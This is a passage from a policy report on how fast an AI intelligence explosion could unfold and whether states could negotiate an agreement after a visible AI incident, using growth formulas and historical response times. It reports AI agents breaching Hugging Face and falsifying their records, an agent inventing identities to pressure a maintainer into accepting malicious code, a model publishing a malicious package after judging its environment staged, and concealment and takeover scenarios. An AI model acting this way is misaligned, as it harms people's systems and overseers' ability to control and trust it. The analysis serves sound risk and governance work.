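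These limits already matter for the 17-month estimate, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months but the ninth takes only about two weeks. If each new generation of models needed a three-month training run, either each generation would have to bring several doublings at once, or most of the late gains would have to come from changes that developers can make without a long run. The formula is therefore more credible for the first year than for the later months, when it predicts the greatest acceleration.

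None of these arguments shows that today's AI is close to the limits. Progress could stop accelerating after a twofold or a hundredfold speed-up, and a hundredfold speed-up would still transform the world.

### How fast AI is improving now

METR's measurements show time horizons growing much faster than they used to. According to figures Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled about every six and a half months over 2019–2025 as a whole, but about every four months from 2023. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. They estimate that if that pace continued, by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete projects that take a person several months.

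The time horizon is an imperfect guide to an intelligence explosion. It has grown partly because companies use more chips. Tadepalli cites an estimate that only about 46 per cent of its growth comes from better software. METR also cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, because its current tasks take people at most that long. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks in the test. AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

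Anthropic has published a more direct measure of how much AI research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time it took. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure warrants some caution.

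Even if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the staff moved to the other 74 per cent, the work would go only about 35 per cent faster overall. AI helps with the rest too, but the calculation shows why automation can advance quickly for a while before overall progress speeds up much.

Workers report larger effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document on Claude Mythos Preview that reported a gain of about four times. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These numbers are all rising, but it is hard to know what they mean for research, since more code does not necessarily lead to better models.

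Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises that score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to make AI research about twice as productive, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, and the effect weakens with each round.

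The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies heavily on what workers say about their own productivity. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result doesn't contradict values of *r* above 1, because *r* describes what would happen if AI did all the research. Humans still do much of it, so the workforce does not grow in proportion to the quality of the software.

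Burtsev's model suggests the threshold might be hard to see even with better data, because just above it, each gain leads to one only slightly larger in the next cycle, which looks like ordinary progress. His model also shows that improvements spreading between companies could make the industry self-amplifying before any single company is. A company that measured only its own research could miss this.

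### Weeks, months or years?

The predictions of the fastest takeoffs are among the oldest. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote that once a self-improving AI passed a critical point, it would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Both wrote before companies built AI by training large language models for months. Chan and colleagues' estimate gives little support to a takeoff within weeks of when acceleration begins, since its first doubling takes 4.5 months. It does allow very large changes within weeks once progress has been accelerating for more than a year.

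Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. AI has spread steadily through Anthropic's research since the spring, which fits his view better than a sudden jump would. But the growth formula also begins slowly, and even Christiano's "gradual" takeoff would be far faster than any economic growth in history.

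Researchers at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, expect something between these views. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They observe that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much to research as humans do, total research effort would therefore start to grow at roughly AI's rate. The argument assumes that AI's growth will continue at least until then, and it depends on more chips as well as better software.

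In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes faster progress. In it, AI goes from matching the best human programmers to far exceeding humans at almost everything in about a year. A scenario is useful for showing how events might fit together, but its start date and its speed are separate guesses, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

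Sceptics stress that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that made progress by choosing ideas and testing them. An agent that always chose the best available idea needed about 9 units of time when each test took one unit, but about 900 when each test took a hundred. In his model, a cleverer agent is faster only because it wastes fewer tests, so its speedup is limited.

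The result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. That is reasonable for a clinical trial or a new material, but less so for software, where a better researcher may think of a smaller or quicker experiment. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields. His argument is therefore stronger against a sudden revolution in nanotechnology or medicine than against a software intelligence explosion, in which the main unavoidable delay is the time needed to train and test models. The delays he describes also offer little protection against cyberattacks like the one on Hugging Face, because AI agents don't need a laboratory to carry them out.

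## Would a visible shock come before capability gains became irreversible?

How long states have to respond depends on when the shock comes as well as on how fast AI improves. Even a two-year takeoff could leave them only weeks if nothing alarmed them until it was nearly over.

A shock could come well before AI progress accelerates. States would then have the time left before the acceleration, perhaps years, and part of the acceleration itself to reach an agreement.

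If the shock came during the acceleration, states might have only months or weeks to agree. Under the central values of the growth formula, progress would be only about a fifth faster than at the start if the shock came three months after AI took over all the research, but five times as fast if it came in the fifteenth month.

Governments might also never recognise a shock, even if incidents happened every week, because officials could treat each one as a technical fault. Nothing would then prompt states to negotiate before capability gains became irreversible.

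### Why shocks might come early

Developers build weaker systems before stronger ones, and weaker systems make more mistakes. Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff also suggests that if a slightly worse AI always comes before a better one, less serious failures should come first too.

The incidents of 2026 partly fit this pattern. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI said earlier models had met the same obstacle in its test environment and given up. The agents that got past it left a trail of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. During tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer saw through the ruse and refused.

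Large numbers of people now use AI agents, so failures also happen in public. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, they searched more than 180,000 transcripts from the social network X and found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents of all kinds for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

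These counts are a poor measure of how AI systems behave. The database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, as Booth (2026) notes in TIME, so more press coverage would raise its total. An observatory run by Shaffer Shane's think tank has recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, but it depends on users posting about them on X, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The observatory thinks it misses many cases, but the number of posts would also rise as more people used agents, even if the agents behaved no worse. The counts do show that people outside the companies regularly see small failures, but hundreds of small failures may not alarm a government.

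### Why they might come too late

Companies use their most capable systems internally before they release them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify what companies must report.

Companies can also miss what their own systems do. Anthropic identified its three breaches, which involved six test runs, by reviewing 141,006 past runs after the Hugging Face attack became public. Outsiders may then learn only part of what happened. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about new evidence that its agents' campaign had been more extensive than the company had disclosed. He said the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate, and he cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. These are a critic's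 allegations, but a government can't easily check them without access to the company's records.

Internal AI systems have already broken out, and a victim noticed. This is good evidence that outsiders would notice breaches, but much weaker evidence that they would notice capability gains, because an AI system can design better training methods without touching an outsider's computer. Governments might see several breaches and still not know that progress inside a company had become five times as fast.

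A capable system might also conceal its aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their own records, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," arguing that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to switch it off. Any disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and the survivors might not conclude that stronger systems were dangerous.

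However, systems probably won't become perfect at concealment in one step, so there should be a period when they try to hide things and fail, as they did in July. But nobody can count the attempts that succeed. Developers may also train a model until it stops showing the signs they know how to look for, which would make later systems look safer whether or not they were.

People can explain away even a visible incident. In *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares name this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. They think his critics were right about that chatbot. But they argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others correctly dismiss it, and everyone then finds it easier to dismiss the same alarm when the technology has improved.

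Some press commentary has played down AI warnings. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* (2026) called the Hugging Face breach impressive and concerning, but argued that most critical infrastructure is physically separated from the internet. A commentator in The Independent described frightening claims about AI as a marketing tactic. Both have a point, since Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure and AI companies benefit from seeming powerful. But physical separation protects less than it seems to. In 2021, criminals reached only the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but the company shut its pipeline as a precaution, causing fuel shortages along the East Coast.

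Some officials did respond to the breach. Within about three weeks, a congressional subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records.

### Would governments act on a clear warning?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argued that governments would waste even a clear warning. He pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly. Governments still did not ban the riskiest experiments after COVID-19, which killed millions and might have started in a laboratory. He thought a ban should have been much easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do the experiments and no large industry depended on them.

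Readers of the essay replied that this was only one case. Governments had acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September, and they had fixed the Y2K computer bug before it did serious damage. One reader who had worked on British policy during the pandemic had found it easy to influence. President Trump also ordered restrictions on the research itself in 2025, but Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned on the issue, writes in *Caring, the problem within* that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. He says it took 13 years to get that far. So action was still possible after the pandemic, but it came more than five years after the emergency began, and in one country.

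Christiano is harder to place in either camp. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe. Yet Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and said these figures expressed his beliefs rather than a model's output.

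Christiano accepts that warnings have come early. Developers train agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. But he also thought AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He wrote that within six months of that point, algorithms could improve more than they have since the transformer was invented nearly a decade ago. On his view, an early warning might still leave less than a year.

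By 16 November Christiano was more worried. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

The evidence so far supports the claim that visible incidents come before capability gains become irreversible. The public has seen several breaches, and nobody has shown that AI has already permanently escaped human control. There is much less evidence that a warning will be impossible to dismiss. If the July breach was the shock, states have already used four months of the time they have to reach an agreement.

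### Why the cause is hard to prove

Swedish scientists did not need Moscow's cooperation to get evidence of the Chernobyl accident, because they could measure the fallout in Sweden with their own instruments. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind indicated roughly where the fallout had come from.

The victim of an AI incident has less to work with. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did in its systems, but its records could not show what instructions they had received. An intrusion might look the same from outside whichever of these causes lay behind it:

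| Possible cause | Evidence that could settle it | Likely demand |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: somebody told the system to attack | The user's account and instructions | Tighter access, criminal charges |
| Misconfiguration: developers left a connection open or set unclear limits | The test's settings and prompts | Better testing procedures |
| The system's own behaviour: it ignored limits that it had the information to recognise | Its recorded reasoning, its training history and repeated tests | Limits on training or release |

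The company owns most of the evidence in the middle column and has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't require it to stop training.

The causes can also combine. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. To complete its task, the model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be an attack on the real internet and was "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Investigators could reasonably disagree about whether to blame the connection or the model.

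IST says that publishing the prompts would help distinguish a model's own behaviour from the effects of badly specified instructions. It also points out that METR agreed to answer only a specific set of questions about the OpenAI breach, which is much narrower than a full investigation of the cause.

Full access might not be enough to explain an AI failure either. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. AI developers can find the setting that left a connection open, but they cannot trace a decision through a neural network in the same way. Instead, they usually retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

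Governments can act before they fully understand a crisis, as they did when they cut CFCs while scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole. But they already suspected the right chemicals. After an AI attack, they might suspect the wrong cause, and a rule against misuse would do little about a system that attacks without being told to.

### What could make capability gains irreversible?

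Nobody can recall a trained model once its weights have spread. If a company publishes them, the date is public, but thieves may leave no trace, and the owner might discover the theft months later or never. States could still limit the damage by controlling the large data centres that a thief would need to run many copies or train a better version. They could do much less about a model that runs on ordinary computers.

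Theft could also remove the option of slowing down. Christiano argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He fears that otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the American developer would not dare to stop even if it saw its own models going wrong. The spread of AI can make human control harder, but it can also preserve a balance between powers because no state keeps the technology to itself.

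Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. Outsiders would struggle to tell when the advantage had become decisive, because the leader has reason to hide its capabilities and may not know whether they are decisive until it uses them.

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Its 1946 proposal for international control failed, and the two countries later made agreements as rivals with comparable weapons. A lead in AI could also fade as knowledge leaks and others catch up. But if progress were accelerating, a lead of a few months could mean a growing gap in capability. The leader could still agree to share the technology or accept limits, but the others would have little to offer in return.

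Whether a loss of control could be reversed depends partly on how capable the system is. Companies and governments could probably isolate a weak agent running on a few stolen servers. Copies could be in any country, so an agreement between states to help one another shut down infected machines would make the response faster. Chan and colleagues also describe a danger that might produce no visible event. A misaligned system doing AI research could "poison" its successors, so that developers unknowingly carried the problem into each new model. If the system were far more capable than the people trying to stop it, an agreement between governments might come too late to undo anything.

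IST's scale for such incidents runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control are fundamentally compromised. IST placed the summer's breaches at Level 2. People can use the scale to compare incidents, but not to estimate how long they have before the next level. Rating an incident also requires evidence that a concealed failure would not provide.

Dependence on AI would probably develop gradually, with no single date to mark it. Engineers who leave research to AI lose practice, and after some years a company may have nobody who can find a fault in its systems. Governments could come to rely on AI in the same way for defence or administration. Chan and colleagues add that leaders who automate important state functions need the cooperation of fewer people to seize power. States could reverse much of this at first by retraining staff and keeping some services running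 without AI. Agreeing to do so together would reduce their fear of falling behind. Going back would become harder each year, and at some point voters or generals might refuse to do it.

The publication of weights is the only one of these changes with an obvious date. A government that waited for proof that capability gains were becoming irreversible would therefore probably wait too long.

### Shocks that speed up the race

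A shock can also make governments want more of the technology. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The American public already knew that the Soviets had hydrogen bombs and were testing long-range missiles, but a Soviet object passing overhead made the danger feel real. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett's dismissal of it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch" had little effect. Within a year the United States had created NASA and passed a law putting large sums into education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was about three times its level before Sputnik.

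The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, opened for signature in January 1967, more than nine years after the launch. By then both superpowers had built large missile forces.

Sputnik harmed nobody, but it frightened Americans because a rival had something they lacked, and the obvious response was to catch up. A sudden advance by a Chinese or American AI company could have the same effect on the other country. An accident at a country's own company is more likely to direct attention to safety, although leaders may still ask what the rival would do if their own country slowed down.

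Even an accident can become a reason to build stronger AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence against other AI systems the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument has force because defenders need good tools against AI-driven attacks. But each new defensive model also improves its developer's ability to do AI research, and a rival cannot easily tell which use matters more.

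Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar after an AI-assisted biological attack. Companies might say the danger was misuse all along and they had to hurry to build AI that could stop the next pandemic. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials in several governments already wanted one. They cite the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they gave an opportunity to some members of the administration who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein.

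### When the disaster takes up everyone's time

An AI-assisted pandemic would get governments' attention, but it could leave them less able to negotiate about AI because ministers would be dealing with hospitals, food supplies and closed borders. WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty almost two years into the COVID-19 emergency, although the emergency itself may not have caused the delay. AI research continued during that time, and OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2020.

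A worse pandemic might also disrupt chip factories and power supplies, which would slow AI progress. But a software intelligence explosion could run on chips that companies already own, and illness would not affect the AI systems doing the research. States could therefore take longer to respond without having much more time before capability gains became irreversible.

Governments might not learn that AI had played a part in a pandemic, because a virus may carry no sign that its maker had help from a chatbot. An AI company could search its records for the conversation, but it may have deleted them, and a careful attacker could have divided the work between several accounts or run a freely available model on a private computer. States would then respond to the pandemic without any particular reason to make rules about AI.

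## How far would capabilities advance while states negotiated?

AI capabilities could advance very little or far too much during five months of negotiation, depending on when the shock came. The table below illustrates how large the difference could be by combining five response times from past crises with estimates of AI growth. It was made for this report and is not a forecast, and some of its assumptions could easily be wrong.

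### The calculation

The steady-pace column assumes that there is no intelligence explosion and that time horizons keep doubling every four months, roughly the current rate according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Four months is about 122 days, so the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(days/122). In the 153 days states took to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, it would grow to 2.4 times its starting length.

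The other two columns use the formula for the pace of progress once AI does all the research:

*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 − *ct*)

Chan and colleagues estimate that a tenfold speed-up would take about 1.5 years. For progress to be ten times as fast, *ct* has to reach 0.9, so *c* is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6 a year. In the early-shock column, the shock comes at the moment of full automation. In the late-shock column, it comes 18 months later, when progress is already ten times as fast.

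Adding up the pace over the whole negotiation (that is, integrating the formula) gives the amount of progress:

*P* = (1/*c*) · ln[(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *c*(*s* + *d*))]

Here *s* is the number of years between full automation and the shock, *d* is the response time in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. *P* is measured in years of progress at the starting pace, which is assumed to be today's pace.

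For 153 days after an early shock, *d* = 0.419 and *s* = 0, so *P* = (1/0.6) · ln(1/0.749) = 0.48 years, or 5.8 months. For 17 days after a late shock, *d* = 0.0465 and *s* = 1.5, so *P* = (1/0.6) · ln(0.1/0.0721) = 0.55 years, or 6.5 months.

| Response time | Measure that took this long | Steady pace: growth in time horizon | Early shock: progress in months at today's pace | Late shock: progress in months at today's pace |
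|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | Resolution 1373 | 1.1 times | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 37 days | Syria's disarmament timetable | 1.2 times | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| 71 days | Announcement of the US–China incident channel | 1.5 times | 2.5 | No result |
| 153 days | Adoption of the Chernobyl conventions | 2.4 times | 5.8 | No result |
| 1,937 days | Adoption of the Pandemic Agreement | About 16 doublings | No result | No result |

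"No result" means the formula has broken down. It predicts infinite progress 609 days after full automation, which is 61 days after the late shock.

At the steady pace, a time horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 38 hours, almost a working week, during a five-month negotiation. The result does not depend much on the exact doubling time. Over 153 days, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 if it doubled every seven months, and by a factor of 3.2 if it doubled every three.

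Sixteen doublings would turn 16 hours into nearly 500 years of one person's full-time work. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it shows that an agreement as slow as the pandemic treaty could come too late even without an intelligence explosion.

### A late shock outweighs fast diplomacy

AI capabilities would advance more during 17 days of talks after the late shock than during 153 days of talks after the early one. Diplomats in the later talks would also have to deal with much more capable systems, because about 3.8 years' worth of progress would already have taken place between full automation and the late shock.

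The same five-month negotiation could therefore be fast enough after an early shock but far too slow after a late one. In the early case, the pace of progress would have risen by only a third by the time states adopted the text, so rules drafted at the start would probably still make sense. In the late case, the negotiators would have been writing rules for systems that companies had since replaced many times.

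Fast diplomacy still helps. If states had to agree before AI made another year's worth of progress, a five-month negotiation would finish in time only if the shock came within about nine months after full automation. A 17-day negotiation could finish in time even if the shock came almost 19 months after full automation. As progress accelerates, each day of delay also allows more of it. After the later shock, negotiating for 37 days instead of 17 would allow another year's worth of progress.

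*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to show how little time such a pace would leave for decisions. If history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

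People and institutions would not speed up as the technology did. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Many official procedures also have minimum durations. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At ten times today's pace, AI would make five months' worth of progress in those 15 days alone.

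AI advisers could help officials draft and compare texts faster. But presidents and legislators would still have to understand what they were agreeing to, and a government might reasonably hesitate to rely on the technology it was trying to restrain.

### How much depends on *c*?

The value of 0.6 comes from a rounded figure, and the estimates behind it are very uncertain. The next table varies *c* over roughly the range of central estimates for the returns to research effort, *r*, and adds one case in which *r* is below 1.

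| *c* per year | Basis | Time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast | Progress in 153 days after an early shock | Progress in 17 days after a shock at the tenfold pace | Time from the tenfold pace until the formula breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | *r* = 0.8 | Never | 4.6 months | – | – |
| 0.35 | *r* = 1.2 | 31 months | 5.4 months | 6.1 months | 104 days |
| 0.6 | Tenfold in 18 months | 18 months | 5.8 months | 6.5 months | 61 days |
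| 0.72 | *r* = 1.39, with software doubling every 4.5 months at the start | 15 months | 6.0 months | 6.8 months | 51 days |
| 1.25 | *r* = 1.9 | 9 months | 7.1 months | 8.4 months | 29 days |

The results for an early shock barely change whether AI progress fades or accelerates explosively. In either case, a five-month negotiation that begins at full automation would see about five to seven months' worth of progress, because acceleration takes time to build up.

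The late-shock results are also fairly stable if "late" means that progress is already ten times as fast as normal. At that pace, 17 days bring as much progress as 170 days (5.6 months) at the normal pace, not counting any further acceleration.

The timing is much less certain. If *c* is 0.35, progress 18 months after full automation is only about twice as fast as at the start, and a shock then would be followed by 1.2 months' worth of progress during a 17-day response. If *c* is 0.72, the formula breaks down a month before that shock. If *r* is 0.8, progress has slowed by then, so only three months' worth would occur during 153 days of talks. In that case, a late shock would be easier to deal with than an early one.

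Governments would find it hard to tell which of these cases they were in. Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, and Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot reveal whether growth would eventually become infinite. Growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent a month, for example, would be alarming, but they could also occur on a much less extreme path. Negotiators would need to know how long the acceleration would last, and they might not be able to work that out from the first few months of data.

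### What the table leaves out

**Greater capability does not always mean greater danger.** AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or cybersecurity, long before it becomes superhuman in general. Chan and colleagues think this could give society more time. AI could also improve defences. In cybersecurity, it might speed up both attack and defence, but in biology the attacker has an advantage because viruses copy themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one.

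Danger can also grow without any new capability. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of a project to secure important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Programmers then struggled to fix them fast enough. If several attackers had obtained the same model, the danger would have grown even without further AI research.

If progress settled at a fast but steady rate, as Ord expects, the late-shock column would have no gaps, because progress would never become infinite. At a limit of ten times today's pace, a response of 71 days would still allow almost two years' worth of progress at today's pace, and one of 153 days would allow 4.2 years' worth. A slow negotiation would therefore still be a problem at that limit, but not at a limit of twice today's pace, where 153 days would bring only ten months' worth.

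Most of the response times in the table end when states adopted or announced something, so they understate how long states took to comply. On day 117 the United States and China were still setting up their incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At the steady pace, AI's time horizon would have nearly doubled by then. The first reports under Resolution 1373 were due on day 107. With AI progress limited to ten times today's pace, those 107 days would allow almost three years' worth of progress at today's pace.

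**A temporary halt would give states more time to negotiate.** If every leading developer suspended research during the talks, capabilities would stop advancing, and even a slow negotiation could succeed. A halt by one country would help for a shorter time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is about a month longer than the Chernobyl negotiations took, but the United States would have lost its lead by the end of the pause.

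States could slow AI progress without stopping it entirely. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability increases and enforced pauses when AI reaches particular levels. If developers held progress to today's pace, 153 days of talks would bring five months' worth of progress instead of several years' worth. But either measure would need its own agreement, or at least parallel decisions by companies that trusted each other to comply. Chip factories would also keep producing during a pause in research, so progress might resume faster than before if the talks failed.

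### Would there be a window at all?

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to create a "narrow opening" for agreement. They consider binding rules almost impossible before a crisis, because the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. A crisis changes that by making inaction worse than cooperation. It doesn't guarantee good rules, though, and they warn that governments and companies that have not prepared will have the rules imposed on them.

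Their view depends on AI changing slowly enough during the negotiations. A similar condition held for banking after the 2008 financial crisis, one of their main examples, because the banks that Basel III covered in 2010 still worked much like those that had failed in 2008. In the steady-pace and early-shock columns, states could use this kind of political opening if they need only months to agree. In the late-shock column, political resistance could collapse as Wilkinson and colleagues expect, but advances in AI could still make the agreement outdated before anyone signed it.

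Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion would "outpace normal policymaking". Unlike Wilkinson and colleagues, they assume that returns to research effort will stay above 1 for long enough after full automation to cause such an explosion. They want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges, because it may be too late to act once an explosion begins.

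Under their own central values, it would probably not close immediately. A government that knew AI had taken over the research would have some time to act, but full automation might produce no public shock. The political assumption behind the early-shock column is therefore optimistic, even though the column's growth estimates are alarming.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development before systems can automate AI research. In the table's terms, the agreement would bind states before *t* reached zero.

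Scher and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that an agreement will become harder to enforce the longer states wait. Today, training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could find and monitor. They expect monitoring to get harder as chips spread and supply bottlenecks ease. Better algorithms would also weaken any limit based on computing power. They propose banning new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, but acknowledge that a run of that size will produce more capable AI in future than it does today.

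If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, then after 153 days of talks a training run at the proposed computation limit would achieve what took 2.2 times as much computation when talks began. After 1,937 days the factor would be about 18,000. A limit that negotiators agreed on at the start could therefore be much looser in effect by the time they signed it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, though that restriction would be much harder to define and check.

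The proposal's weakness is that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, as Scher and colleagues accept. Wilkinson and colleagues would say that only a crisis can create that will. The two groups differ mainly over what states would lose by waiting. Waiting could make agreement easier if a survivable shock comes early, or impossible if the shock comes late or is itself the loss of control.

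Other writers expect slow progress and so ample time. Anthropic describes a future in which AI improvement stalls because chips or electricity run short, or because good research judgement requires an idea that nobody has found yet. It says this would give governments the most time to adapt, but considers it unlikely because none of its measurements has begun to level off. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though independent measurements of time horizons also support it so far.

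Luuk gives a more theoretical reason to expect slow progress. In his simulation, when the remaining discoveries were easy to find, even an agent searching at random found them quickly, and the most intelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast. Intelligence helped much more when good ideas were rare. But in the physical world, telling good ideas from bad ones requires experiments that take time. He concludes that the conditions that make superintelligence useful also limit how fast it can work. Like his point about slow tests, this argument applies less to AI research than to work in the physical world.

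The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compares this view with the much faster scenario in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid improvement in the laboratory and still expect governments to have time, because they assume a long delay between a new capability and its effects on the world.

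That assumption matters more to their case than the absence of an intelligence explosion. Even at the steady pace, AI would advance enormously during a negotiation as slow as the one on pandemics. States would have ample time only if growth fell well below its current rate or if new capabilities took years to become dangerous. Such a delay is plausible for hospitals or courts, which have to change how they work before they can rely on AI. It offers less protection when a company is the first to use the system it develops, as would happen if AI took over AI research.

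## What could be prepared in advance to shorten the response?

States can do much of the work on an agreement before a crisis, as the IAEA did when it published guidelines on nuclear accidents in 1984 and 1985. An AI agreement would need more than a text, because the United States and China would each want a way to check that the other was complying. Building one is probably the slowest part, so starting on it early would save the most time.

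### Detection and cause

Governments need to detect an acceleration in AI research before they can respond to it. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms are improving. The reports would also cover incidents involving internal systems and how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. Economists need that breakdown to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. The reports could therefore help governments judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, as well as whether one has started.

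A company could misreport, or fail to notice what its own systems were doing. To guard against this, independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally. Auditors could also work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Only companies near the frontier of AI research ability would face the strictest rules.

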